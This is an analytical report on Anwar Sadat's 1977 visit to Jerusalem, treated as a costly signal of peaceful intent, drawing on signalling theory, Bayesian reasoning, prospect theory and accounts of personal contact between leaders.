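# Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem as a costly signal of peaceful intent

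## The visit of November 1977

Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, landed in Israel on the evening of 19 November 1977. Egypt did not recognise Israel and was formally at war with it. He addressed the Knesset, Israel's parliament, the next day and left on the 21st. OUPblog's *Egypt's President Sadat addresses Israeli Knesset* lists him as the first leader of an Arab nation to speak there. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979. The visit has become a standard example of a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to perform than a state with peaceful ones.

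Egypt and Israel had fought four wars, in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. In 1967 Israel captured the Sinai peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, along with the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Syria's Golan Heights. Sadat, who became president in 1970, began the war of October 1973 by sending troops across the Suez Canal and through the Israeli line on its eastern bank. The fighting later turned against Egypt, but two US-brokered disengagement agreements left Egypt in control of the canal and Israel in control of most of Sinai. Throughout this period Egypt refused to recognise Israel or to deal with it face to face in public, though envoys had met secretly in Morocco in September 1977. Egyptian delegates did not greet Israelis at international meetings, and for negotiations Egypt required a mediator who would meet each side separately.

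By the autumn of 1977, US President Jimmy Carter was trying to reconvene the Geneva peace conference, but preparations had stalled over the agenda and who should represent the Palestinians. Hermann Eilts, then the US ambassador in Cairo, recalls in Alterman's *Sadat and His Legacy* (1998) that Sadat complained of peace "slipping through my fingers for procedural reasons".

### From the announcement to the invitation

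Sadat made the announcement on 9 November, in a speech to the Egyptian parliament. According to Eilts, he put his text aside to make it, about four-fifths of the way through a two-hour address. The passage, which survives as Sadat's *Speech to the Egyptian Parliament* (1977), is mostly defiant and concerns Geneva. He told the deputies that Egypt would accept any procedure, because none could stop him from demanding the land Israel took in 1967 and a Palestinian state. He said he would go to the ends of the earth to keep one of his soldiers from being wounded, and that Israel would be astonished to hear he was ready to go "to their house, to the Knesset itself". The deputies applauded, as did Yasser Arafat, the head of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who was in the audience.

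Hardly anyone in Israel took Sadat's offer to come literally. Officials joked about it, as Shoufani reported in *The Reaction in Israel to the Sadat Initiative* (1978), and assumed that he was speaking for effect. But Menachem Begin, the right-wing prime minister who had taken office that June, replied the next day that Israel would receive Sadat with the honours due to a president and negotiate without preconditions, according to the press release listed in the Israel State Archives' *No More War*. On 11 November, Begin broadcast an appeal to the Egyptian people, proposing that the two nations swear a silent oath of no more wars, bloodshed or threats. Begin therefore used the slogan "no more war", now associated with Sadat, before Sadat did, at least that week. On 12 November, Begin verbally invited Sadat at a political event in Tel Aviv.

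Television sped up the arrangements. On Monday 14 November Walter Cronkite, the anchor of CBS News, interviewed Sadat, who said he was only waiting for the proper invitation. According to an account on the blog News Media Maven (2010) by a colleague sitting beside Cronkite, the colleague jumped up to alert the Tel Aviv bureau while Cronkite mouthed an order to get Begin. No satellite link was free, so camera crews filmed Begin and Cronkite at their desks as they talked by telephone. One of Begin's aides, writing in The Jewish Chronicle's *1977*, puts Cronkite's call on the 12th and remembers a makeshift studio in a Tel Aviv hotel. Monday is more likely, since Eliahu Ben Elissar, another close aide to Begin, also recalled in the Alterman volume that Sadat said he was ready on the Monday night.

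Sadat wanted the invitation in writing. Ben Elissar remembered that this demand first persuaded Israeli officials that he might really come. On 15 November the Knesset approved the invitation and Begin wrote it. Begin's *Letter of Invitation to Anwar Sadat* (1977) offers the Knesset's rostrum, meetings with government and opposition parties, and a choice of dates, Monday the 21st or from Thursday the 24th, because Begin was due in London in between. Sadat had told Eilts that he could not accept such a letter directly from Israel and that it must come through Carter. So Eilts woke him early on the 16th and read it to him twice, a few hours before Sadat left for Damascus to see Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad.

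Sadat chose the date himself. While he was in Syria, his vice president, Hosni Mubarak, had the Americans ask Israel what time "a certain president" might arrive on a Saturday. Israel answered that he could come any time after six in the evening, when the Jewish Sabbath would be over. On 17 November, after returning, Sadat accepted the invitation in front of photographers. The letter was still in Cairo, so he held up a holiday greeting from the American president and nodded over it. Egypt's foreign minister resigned over the trip, and Carter mentioned the resignation to Begin by telephone. The State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1977) records Carter telling Begin that Sadat had run high risks and needed something tangible to take home. Begin replied by praising the two American ambassadors.

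On Friday 18 November, the day before Sadat landed, the visit was nearly derailed when Israeli military intelligence reported that Egypt was moving heavy forces towards the Suez Canal. At a tense consultation in Jerusalem, one minister suggested a partial mobilisation in case of a surprise attack. Begin listened to everybody and kept to the schedule. According to the aide's account in The Jewish Chronicle, the Israelis learned only afterwards that Egypt had moved its forces because Israeli training manoeuvres in Sinai a few days earlier had made the Egyptians suspect that Israel was preparing something.

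This is a small and very clear example of what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened, so both arm although neither wants war. While Israeli officials were preparing to welcome Egypt's president, the Israeli exercise led to the Egyptian deployment, which almost led to an Israeli mobilisation. That mobilisation would have given Egypt a much better reason for alarm than the exercise had.

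### Three days in Israel

Sadat's plane landed at Ben Gurion Airport at about eight on Saturday evening. A military band played both anthems. Ben Elissar recalled that it had learned the Egyptian one from Cairo radio because nobody had the sheet music. Some 2,500 foreign correspondents were in the country, and 10,000 soldiers, police and security staff guarded Sadat.

Sadat greeted a line of people he had recently fought against. Mordechai Gur, the chief of staff, had suggested in a newspaper interview that the trip might be cover for war preparations. Sadat told him "I wasn't bluffing", according to i24NEWS's *With historic 1977 visit, Egypt's Sadat turned Israel's reality on its head* (2017). He joked to Ariel Sharon, who had led the Israeli counter-attack across the canal in 1973, that he would lock him up if he crossed again. The eyewitness in The Jerusalem Post's *Bygone Days* heard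 Golda Meir, prime minister during that war, ask Sadat why he could not have come before it and saved the lives lost on both sides.

Sadat and Begin then drove to the King David Hotel in Jerusalem and talked alone in Sadat's suite. Begin proposed that the two countries settle whatever happened between them by peaceful means, and Sadat agreed. Ben Elissar thought this the most important meeting of the process until the signing of the treaty.

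Sunday the 20th was the Feast of the Sacrifice, a Muslim holiday. Sadat prayed at Al-Aqsa and visited the Church of the Holy Sepulchre and Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. JTA's *The Topic Was Peace* reports that he laid a wreath at a memorial to Israel's fallen soldiers on his way into the Knesset that afternoon. It also reports the trumpet fanfare, the standing ovation and the live broadcast around the world.

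### What Sadat offered and what he demanded

The *Transcripts of Anwar el-Sadat and Menahem Begin Addresses to the Israeli Parliament* (1977) contains one large concession, which Sadat made without hedging. He admitted that the Arabs had rejected Israel and refused to meet Israelis anywhere, but said that now "we welcome you among us with full security and safety". He accepted Israel as an accomplished fact and said it could live within its borders, safe from attack. Egypt would agree to any international guarantees Israel chose, from the superpowers or others, provided Egypt received the same ones.

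His terms for a settlement came as five points:

- an end to the occupation of the Arab territories taken in 1967;
- self-determination for the Palestinians, including a state of their own;
- the right of every state in the region to live in peace within secure and guaranteed boundaries;
- a commitment by all of them to the principles of the United Nations Charter, above all the settlement of disputes without force;
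- an end to the state of belligerency.

He left little room for negotiation on the first two. He said he had not come to request complete withdrawal, including from Arab Jerusalem, because it was not open to argument, and that there could be no peace without the Palestinians. He ruled out the deal that many Israelis would have liked best, a separate peace between Egypt and Israel that left out the Palestinians and the other Arab states. He also refused a partial peace that would end the fighting and postpone the other issues, and a third disengagement agreement. His one visible courtesy to Israeli feeling was that he never named the PLO. The newspaper *Maariv*, which Shoufani cites, reported that the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, had suggested this to an Egyptian minister on the drive from the airport.

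The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1977) for 21 November found that the demands in Sadat's address did not depart from Egypt's known terms and that he offered no new idea for negotiating them. In the agency's reading, Sadat wanted his audience to notice his presence, which was meant to show that he accepted Israel and was sincere. Moshe Shamir, a member of the Knesset, also distinguished the address from the visit, complaining that the address was not like the act of coming.

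Begin offered no territorial concessions in his reply. He praised Sadat's courage, spoke at length about the Holocaust and the Jewish people's tie to the land, and reminded Sadat that they disagreed on borders. He insisted that everything was negotiable and that neither side could set conditions. He declared Israel open to Egyptian visitors and invited the president of Syria and the king of Jordan to follow Sadat's example.

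Sadat did not say "no more war" in the speech. The closest he came was asking Israelis to tell their sons that the past wars were "the last of wars". He did say it privately to the defence minister, Ezer Weizman, who reported his words to fellow ministers: "Believe me, no more war. I am a man of my word" (Israel State Archives, 2017). At a joint press conference with Begin on the 21st, after meeting the Knesset's parties, Sadat offered a similar phrase, "no war after October", as a slogan for both nations. Begin went further and announced that they had already reached a momentous agreement on no more war and no more bloodshed.

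In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Joint Press Conference with Egyptian President Sadat and Text of Agreed Communique* (1977), a reporter asks Sadat whether he is cancelling his earlier threats to retake the land by force. Sadat answers that whatever happens, the two countries should talk instead of going to war, then adds that only the details of withdrawal are open to discussion. Dayan took the second point seriously. According to JTA's *Cabinet Meeting Reaffirms Importance of Sadat's Visit*, he held that the promise not to go to war depended on Israel's leaving all Arab territory and that Sadat had kept the option of fighting. Sadat's reply to the reporter sounds less conditional than that, but his Knesset speech did warn of slaughter if Israel wasted the chance. Nobody wrote the pledge down, and the communiqué that Begin read out proposes only further dialogue leading towards peace treaties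 at Geneva.

Sadat withheld many concessions. He withdrew no troops and cut no arms. The two countries remained in a state of war, without embassies. When a reporter raised the Arab economic boycott, Sadat called it a side issue. He did not even invite Begin to Cairo, and both men declined to explain why. According to Ben Elissar, Dayan asked Sadat on the Sunday whether he meant a peace treaty, and Sadat replied that he absolutely did not, only a peace in accordance with the United Nations Charter.

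Begin's summary for Carter, which the American ambassador, Lewis, forwarded in *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*, records few agreements. The two leaders would go to Geneva as soon as feasible, with no date given. Dayan would meet a personal representative of Sadat. The defence ministers would try to arrange ways to rule out an unintended clash, perhaps the most practical item after the scare of the 18th. Sadat also went home with a copy of Israel's draft peace treaty.

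### The visit as a signal

The military balance was the same on 22 November as on the 18th, so anything the three-day visit had achieved by then came from changing what people believed.

In explaining his visit, Sadat told the Knesset that a psychological barrier of suspicion, fear and deception stood between the two nations and made up 70 percent of the problem. At the press conference he described the remaining 30 percent as substance and admitted that there had been no time to make progress on it. His approach was what international relations scholars call reassurance, which means trying to convince a rival that one's aims are compatible with its safety.

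Israelis had reason to doubt Sadat's word that he wanted peace. A leader planning an attack would say the same thing to make his enemy relax, and Sadat's army had surprised them four years earlier. The visit was a costly signal, one that made less sense for a country planning war than for one seeking peace. If Egypt had been planning a fifth war, sending its president to Jerusalem would have given Israel the acceptance it had wanted for decades, gained Egypt nothing in exchange, and caused a quarrel with the Arab governments whose help it would soon need. An Egypt that wanted a settlement would have made the same sacrifices, but it could hope to get Sinai back in return. Israelis therefore had grounds to think peaceful intentions more likely after the visit than before it.

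The visit was evidence of peaceful intent only if Sadat was more likely to make it when he wanted peace than when he did not. What Sadat stood to lose by going does not settle that by itself. Two days after the announcement, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* warned that he might be seeking publicity to persuade Washington to press Israel for concessions. An Egypt with no interest in living beside Israel could have wanted that too. The more the trip served that purpose, the weaker it was as evidence of good faith.

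The first reactions do not settle whether the signal worked. Before Sadat landed, the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1977) of 18 November judged that his plan to come had somewhat reduced Israel's distrust of the Arabs. But The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reveals new details on Sadat's historic visit to Israel* (2017) reports that on 22 November, after Sadat had returned to Egypt, Israel's senior officers were still divided over whether the visit was a brilliant trick or a sincere initiative. It also reports that Gur spoke of an instruction to prepare the brigades for war.

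People who took part in the diplomacy still disagree about whether the visit changed what Israelis believed about Egypt's intentions, and whether any such change brought about the peace. William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East in Carter's National Security Council, credits the visit with a fundamental change in Israeli public opinion. In Ynet's *40 years since Sadat visit* (2017), he also calls it misleading, because it left the impression that Egyptians and Israelis could now settle matters by themselves, and the talks that followed soon broke down. Aryeh Naor, Begin's cabinet secretary, says in the same article that the ground was already prepared and that decisions taken in secret really determine such moves.

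## The view that the visit reassured Israel

The Washington Institute, the think tank that held the conference behind Alterman's 1998 volume on Sadat, writes in the book's preface that Sadat "broke through the mistrust and animosity of three decades of war". People who share this view disagree about how three days in Israel could have had such an effect. The cost explanation is that Sadat accepted losses that an Egypt planning war would not have accepted, and Israelis sensibly concluded that he wanted peace. The contact explanation is that Israelis were shocked to see the enemy's president walk off a plane, shake hands and speak to them, and this unsettled habits of suspicion that argument had never changed.

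A leader who thinks the visit reassured Israel because it was a costly signal might look for another costly signal that can be sent from home, by letter, but one who thinks the personal contact reassured Israel would have to travel.

### Who has to pay

The cost explanation rests on signalling models, which economists developed in the 1970s and international relations scholars later borrowed. In these models, one state, the sender, knows its own real aims, but another, the receiver, does not know them. Those aims are the sender's type, and in the simplest case Egypt is one of two types. A peaceful Egypt would live beside Israel if it got its land back, while a hostile Egypt would use any calm to prepare for the next war. Both types would claim to want peace, so Israel needs an act that distinguishes them.

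The political scientist Brandon Yoder argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that a credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but may cost an honest one nothing. The relevant cost is the net cost, since a hostile Egypt would have weighed the trip's costs against benefits such as a relaxed Israeli army and the American pressure that *Haaretz* had warned of.

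In practice, Yoder argues, reassuring an adversary is harder than threatening one, because even honest senders usually have to sacrifice a good deal. A government that means to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on fighting, because it will never have to break its word. A government that means peace can cut its forces, pass up easy conquests, sign arms control agreements that favour the other side or buy only defensive weapons, but most of these steps leave it more exposed to attack, whatever its aims. Peaceful governments therefore hold back and send signals weak enough for hostile governments to copy.

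Sadat disbanded no units when he went to Jerusalem, and the Egyptian army could defend the canal as well after the visit as before it. The trip did Egypt political harm, which it would suffer even if its intentions were peaceful, but it did not make the country easier to invade. That may be why Sadat could send such a large signal. But Egypt also remained just as able to attack, so any comfort Israel took from the visit had to come from a judgement about Egyptian intentions.

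In Yoder's account, a government has reason to reassure a rival only when the rival is unsure of the government's aims, when those aims are not so extreme that the government would rather pursue them at once, and when the rival can protect itself in ways that hurt the government. Israel protected itself against Egypt by holding Sinai, which kept the Egyptian army far from Israeli towns but also kept Egypt from its own territory. Sadat had reason to reassure Israelis because they might return Sinai if they felt safe without it. If Israel had been unable to protect itself at Egypt's expense, Sadat would have done better to sound as tough as possible.

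Sadat still sounded fairly tough, which a simple model with one question and two types does not explain. Yoder allows for states that reassure on one issue while showing resolve on another, and cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Sadat's address to the Knesset combined reassurance and resolve in this way, accepting Israel's existence but refusing to bargain over the occupied land. Time, which made Sadat its man of the year, described his demands as tough and familiar, and his words of acceptance as far more important. A dispatch of 23 November from Jerusalem, on the website of the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, reported initial disappointment with the hard-line speech but also guarded optimism.

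The hard demands may even have helped reassure Israel, since someone who doesn't intend to keep a bargain has little reason to haggle over its terms in advance. But they also left Israelis unable to tell which of Sadat's goals lay behind his friendly act, a problem Yoder calls issue ambiguity. Sadat might have come because he had accepted Israel for good, or because he wanted Sinai above all. He would have come in either case, but unless he had accepted Israel for good, Israel could not rely on him once he had Sinai.

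### The arithmetic of belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes the argument exact. The figures here are invented, since nobody measured Israeli officials' beliefs in these terms. Suppose that before the announcement an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Egypt wants peace. The official also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a peaceful Egypt would make the visit, because many sincere leaders would not dare, and a 5 percent chance that a hostile Egypt would.

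Imagine 1,000 Egypts. Of these, 200 are peaceful, and 100 of them send their president to Jerusalem. The other 800 are hostile, and 40 of them do the same. An official who sees the president's plane land is looking at one of 140 visits, of which 100 are sincere. As a formula:

P(peaceful | visit) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71 percent

Now suppose the official agrees with *Haaretz* that a hostile Egypt might well come for the publicity, and puts that probability at 0.3. Then 240 hostile Egypts make the trip alongside the 100 peaceful ones, and the official's belief that Egypt is peaceful rises only to 29 percent. Sadat has made the same sacrifices, but the official still thinks Egypt is probably hostile.

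The result depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is ten to one in the first case and five to three in the second. If both original probabilities were ten times smaller, 0.05 and 0.005, the official would still arrive at 71 percent. The world's astonishment at the visit was therefore not in itself evidence of Sadat's intentions, because even an extremely rare act gives the receiver no information if both types are equally unlikely to perform it.

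The smaller numbers do change what Israel could have learned if Sadat had stayed home. With the original numbers, a peaceful Egypt makes the visit half the time, so the absence of a visit lowers the official's belief that Egypt is peaceful from 20 percent to about 12. With the smaller numbers, it falls only to about 19. This bears on Yoder's point about costly reassurance. If even sincere leaders rarely dare to take such a step, a rival's failure to take it is little evidence of bad faith.

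Two officials can also agree on everything about the visit and still disagree afterwards about Sadat's intentions. An official who thought there was a 5 percent chance that he wanted peace ends at about 34 percent, while one who started at 50 ends at 91. Some experimental evidence from the Knesset suggests that politicians differ in this way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon put hypothetical crises to Israeli parliamentarians. They found that costly signals generally worked, but that how far politicians believed them varied with their general outlook on foreign policy. The signals in that experiment conveyed resolve, and politicians may judge offers of peace differently. Still, the split among Israel's senior officers on 22 November does not show that Sadat's signal failed, because officers who began with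 different levels of suspicion would be expected to disagree.

### Four kinds of cost

So far, this report has used "cost" for anything a hostile Egypt would have disliked. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can attach a cost to their words. They can sink costs, by accepting a loss at the outset that they will not recover. Or they can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for example by giving it in front of an audience that will punish them for breaking it.

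Quek (2021) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that sunk costs and tied-hands costs differ both in when the sender bears them and in whether they depend on what it does next. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does next, but bears a tied-hands cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Two other combinations are possible. Instalment costs come later, whatever the sender does, while reducible costs come immediately but can be recovered if the sender follows through. The visit involved some of each type of cost.

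| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What could cancel it | In Sadat's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | Nothing | Acceptance of Israel from the Knesset's rostrum; the foreign minister's resignation; the danger of the trip |
| Tying hands | Later | Keeping the promise | Public promises of security and an end to war |
| Instalment | Later, often repeatedly | Nothing, in the pure case | Continuing hostility from Arab governments and from opponents at home |
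| Reducible | At once | Following through | Standing in the Arab world, spent in the hope of recovering Sinai |

The visit's sunk cost is the easiest part of the signal to see. Egypt had withheld its acceptance of Israel for almost thirty years, which had made that acceptance valuable, and Sadat granted much of it in one afternoon in Jerusalem, though he still withheld a peace treaty and an embassy.

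Yoder gives reasons to doubt that Sadat's promises tied his hands as strongly as their worldwide publicity suggests. A domestic audience that distrusts the enemy will not punish its leader for breaking a promise to that enemy, and may even approve. Experiments have found that the audience costs of assurances are weaker than those of threats, or do not exist. Egyptians who had lived through four wars with Israel were not likely to turn on Sadat for going back on his promises to it. Foreign audiences may have mattered more. Yoder notes that an ally can hold a state to its word if the state needs the ally and the ally can leave without much harm to itself. The United States was not Egypt's formal ally, but Sadat was counting on American help to recover his land, and attacking Israel so soon after it had welcomed him would have put that help at risk.

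Quek illustrates instalment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining it each year is an instalment cost. Some instalment costs are unavoidable, but the sender might stop bearing others, so the receiver has to guess how long the sender will continue. Sadat's were mostly avoidable, because he could have tried to mend his quarrel with the Arab governments at any time by denouncing his own initiative. Each month that he did not gave Israelis a little more evidence of his intent, though they could not yet have this evidence in November 1977.

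Reducible costs come closest to explaining why a peaceful Egypt would have made the trip and a hostile one would not. Quek's own examples are threats. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy went to the expense of evacuating American families from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation would be useful only if fighting broke out, so it made his readiness to fight easier to believe. Sadat's visit used the same mechanism to signal peace. He gave up standing in the Arab world and would gain something in return only if he went through with a settlement.

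Sadat's visit fits Quek's account imperfectly. The sender Quek describes can earn the money back by its own conduct, while Sadat also needed the cooperation of Begin, who had promised him no territory.

Quek also tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that X's threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Depending on the group, X had already incurred the cost, would incur it if it backed down, would incur it in instalments, or could recover it by carrying out the threat (a "reducible" cost). Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A high cost of any kind made the threat more believable, but a low cost helped only when it was reducible. If people judge peace offers in the same way, the chance of winning back Sinai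 made Sadat's signal more convincing than its cost alone would have. But the experiment tested threats between unnamed countries, and Yoder argues that threats and reassurances work differently.

It may also matter who in the sending country bears the cost. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) examined nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War, including arms control proposals and troop reductions, and concluded that whether an attempt was costly does not explain whether American officials believed it. The officials looked for signs that Soviet leaders had put their own positions at risk by acting against the wishes of the army or other powerful groups at home. Leaders can pass other costs on to the population. All nine cases involve the same two governments, so the finding may not apply elsewhere. By Bowen's standard, though, Sadat's signal was strong,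 because he overrode his foreign minister and tied himself so closely to the result that nobody else could have taken the blame.

### Sadat's gamble

Sadat accepted all this without any commitment from Begin. Berenji (2020), in *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, draws on recently declassified archives and uses prospect theory to explain why. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the theory in *Prospect Theory* to describe how people actually choose when outcomes are uncertain. They found that people tend to be cautious when they stand to gain and to take risks when they face a certain loss. In one of their problems, most people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, most people preferred the gamble, although it would cost them more on average.

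A leader's willingness to take risks then depends on what he counts as a loss. According to Berenji, Sadat never accepted that Sinai was gone. An Egyptian president who had accepted the border left by the 1967 war would have found the quiet of 1977 tolerable, but Sadat saw it as a continuing loss that neither war nor American mediation had reversed. As Carter's efforts to reconvene the Geneva conference dragged on, Sadat became willing to take greater risks and decided on direct talks with Israel. He understood that the talks would fail while Israelis feared him, so he first tried to reduce that fear, hoping that a more secure Israel would trade land for peace.

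Prospect theory can account for Sadat's willingness to take a risk, but not for his choice of this one. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon apply the same psychology to national leaders and find that dislike of a sure loss usually makes them reluctant to settle, so they fight on in the hope of winning everything back. Sadat had gambled on war in 1973, and a fifth war in 1978 would have fit the theory as well as the flight to Jerusalem did. His reading of Israeli fears explains why he chose the flight, and on this point Berenji's argument relies on archival evidence and draws little on Kahneman and Tversky's theory.

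Sadat may also have had no special taste for risk. If Geneva would not produce an agreement and Egypt could not win a war, he might have gone to Jerusalem simply because every other course was worse. To distinguish prospect theory from this simpler explanation, one would have to show that Sadat passed up a safer course with prospects at least as good. Geneva is the obvious candidate, since Carter was still working on it, but Sadat had little faith left in it by November.

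*Accepting Risks and Making Bold Gestures*, a dissertation by Berenji, compares Sadat with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and the Indian prime minister Atal Behari Vajpayee. Governments in a long rivalry are usually advised to begin with small steps, because a large concession looks weak, encourages the rival and invites trouble at home. These three leaders ignored this advice when they faced a strong, hawkish government, found the rivalry expensive and saw negotiations deadlocked. They had also lost patience with their own diplomats or with the mediators.

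If Sadat went to Jerusalem because he lacked alternatives, Israelis might reasonably have given the trip less weight, since desperation could lead a hostile leader to take risks as well as a peaceful one. Suppose desperation raises the probability of a visit from 0.5 to 0.9 for a peaceful Egypt and from 0.05 to 0.15 for a hostile one. The official who initially put the chance that Egypt was peaceful at 20 percent would then raise it to 60 percent, instead of 71. Desperation weakens the signal only to the extent that it lowers the ratio between the two probabilities. A desperate leader hostile to Israel would also still have needed a reason to think that recognising it would help him.

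The more serious worry is that a leader who wants peace because he has run out of alternatives may stop wanting it once he has alternatives again. Prospect theory gives some reassurance here. Once Egypt had Sinai back, the loss that made Sadat reckless would be gone. Since people are usually careful with gains, he would then be less likely to risk Sinai in another war.

In *Building trust between enemies*, Chang Liao (2012) applied a costly-signalling model to five rivalries, including Egypt and Israel from 1974 to 1979, and concluded that less vulnerable states are more likely to make the first move. On that view, Sadat's willingness to go first would suggest confidence rather than desperation. Egypt does not fit this conclusion neatly, since Israel held the disputed land and Egypt had failed to retake it by force, though crossing the canal in 1973 had given Sadat a reputation at home that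 he could put at risk. Chang Liao also found that trust followed when the receiving state answered with costly signals of its own instead of taking advantage, which implies that a first gesture is not enough by itself.

### The psychological barrier

The arithmetic assumes that officials weigh evidence fairly. Sadat did not think that officials on either side did. Daily News Egypt's *The psychological-cognitive barriers to peace* opens with a passage from his Knesset address in which he said that the wall between the two nations included "a barrier of distorted and eroded interpretation of every event and statement". He reckoned in the address that 70 percent of the conflict was psychological. History News Network quotes him as saying 90 percent during the visit, and adds that he was exaggerating but that it hardly matters.

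The psychologists Daniel Bar-Tal and Eran Halperin, quoted in *Societal Beliefs and Emotions as Socio-Psychological Barriers to Peaceful Conflict Resolution*, have since described something similar. They argue that long conflicts leave people with rigid beliefs and emotions, which lead them to take in information selectively. People then miss news that might help to make peace, or interpret it as confirming what they already thought.

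The cost explanation has real difficulty with an official who believes Egyptians capable of any trick. If this official thinks a hostile Egypt would send its president to Jerusalem with probability 0.5, the same as a peaceful Egypt, the visit does not change the official's estimate of whether Egypt is hostile. A bigger gesture would not help, because it would only look like a more elaborate trick. Gur, the chief of staff, reasoned roughly this way when he suggested that the trip might be cover for war preparations. According to the contact explanation, the visit succeeded because it interfered with this reasoning, which more evidence of the usual sort could not have done.

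The social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who spent decades bringing Israelis and Palestinians together in unofficial workshops, took up Sadat's phrase in a 1985 article on the Egyptian-Israeli talks. His later work *The Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process and Its Vicissitudes* treats an attitude as a mixture of belief and feeling that a whole society can share, and that changes as people act and deal with one another. It follows that Israelis needed some interaction with an Egyptian to change their view of Egypt, because reasoning alone could not have changed it.

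Kelman describes how Israelis and Palestinians for years refused to deal with each other's real leaders, because talking to them would have meant admitting that they represented a nation. Each side looked instead for more congenial people to talk to, who had little standing among their own. Both sides slowly came to believe that a negotiating partner existed, a belief that helped make the Oslo agreement of 1993 possible. Egypt had long insisted on a mediator who would meet each side separately, for a similar reason. Sadat publicly abandoned that practice when he addressed Israel's government and opposition together in the Knesset. His appearance there let Israelis see directly that they had a partner in Egypt, rather than having to infer it.

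Kelman argues that steps towards peace make people both more hopeful and more afraid. People who want a compromise welcome the process, while those who reject one mobilise against it. Even someone who longs for peace may begin to fear that one concession will lead to another until the nation itself is in danger. A visit that made peace seem close would therefore also have raised fears about the concessions peace would require.

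Unlike earlier contacts, the visit was a surprise. In *Gestures of Conciliation* (2000), the conflict researcher Christopher Mitchell studied what makes an enemy notice a conciliatory gesture and recognise it as one. Governments in a long conflict regularly receive friendly-sounding messages and have routines for dismissing them. A gesture is more likely to succeed if it departs sharply from past behaviour, is hard to reverse and is visibly voluntary. Costliness also matters in this account, but novelty serves a separate purpose by making the gesture harder to dismiss as routine.

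The events of November 1977 partly support Mitchell's view. Sadat's announcement was novel, but Israeli officials dismissed it as rhetoric and joked about it. They continued to do so until he asked for a written invitation, and his arrival made that dismissal untenable. Earlier Arab contacts with Israel had been secret and had not involved ordinary Israelis. This time, cameras followed Sadat everywhere, and he addressed the public directly, bypassing both governments. According to History News Network, public diplomacy has rarely played so dramatic a role in modern history, and the visit led Israelis to see the conflict as manageable rather than intractable.

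### Judging sincerity face to face

A small group of Israelis could judge Sadat in person, not only on television. In *The Personal Touch* (2012), Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked why leaders so often claim to have learned from a meeting whether a counterpart is sincere. This makes little sense in a strict signalling model, because a liar can smile and give his word as easily as an honest man. Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue that people judge sincerity by tone, expression and manner, which they believe are hard to fake, and that leaders find such first-hand impressions more vivid than intelligence reports and act on them.

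Officials do look for clues of this kind. Bowen opens with a March 1972 conversation in which President Nixon and his chief arms negotiator tried to work out whether the Soviet delegation had become serious about an agreement. The negotiator's evidence was that the Russians were keeping more normal hours and drinking less.

Israeli leaders got better clues to Sadat's intentions in Jerusalem. Begin talked alone with him on the first evening, and Sadat privately promised Weizman, the defence minister, "no more war". In the signalling model the promise was worthless, because Sadat could have told Weizman anything, but Weizman thought it worth passing on to the cabinet.

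Such impressions can be wrong. The standard example is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and came away believing that he could rely on Hitler's word. Hall and Yarhi-Milo include him among their cases. Sadat was also a gifted performer, and anyone who wanted to discount his charm could do so. But the contact explanation requires only that meeting or watching Sadat made Israelis less afraid of him, whether or not they judged his character well. Bowen tested a "face-to-face theory" of this kind against his own on the Soviet cases and found more support for the view that officials look for political risk.

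### When Israelis should have changed their minds

The two explanations can both be true. An official who has just watched Sadat lay a wreath for fallen Israeli soldiers may find it harder to believe that a hostile Egypt would have sent him, and may then give proper weight to the risks and losses Sadat accepted by going. But the explanations differ on when the visit should have had its effect and which Israelis it should have affected most.

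If the visit reassured Israelis because it was a costly signal, the announcement on 9 November should have moved opinion only a little, because Sadat had said something awkward in front of Arafat and the Egyptian parliament but could still have let the matter drop. Belief should have risen steeply between the 15th and the 18th, when he committed himself to a date and his foreign minister resigned. The landing itself should have added only the certainty that he would not cancel. After he went home, belief should have kept rising as he suffered the consequences and Israelis saw what Arab governments were prepared to do to him. It should have made little difference whether an Israeli had watched the broadcasts or read about them a week later.

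If surprise and contact reassured Israelis, most of the change in their views should have come after Sadat landed at eight o'clock on Saturday evening. The change should have been greatest among the people who met him, large among those who watched him, and smallest among officers who knew of him mainly through intelligence reports about Egyptian divisions.

The events of those few days do not distinguish very well between the costly-signal and personal-contact explanations. The CIA judged that Israeli distrust had eased slightly before Sadat landed, which fits the costly-signal explanation, but a week of astonishing news might have had the same effect even if no one considered what Sadat stood to lose. Senior officers' doubts on the 22nd are to be expected if personal contact mattered, but also because their job was to start from a low estimate of Egypt's good faith.

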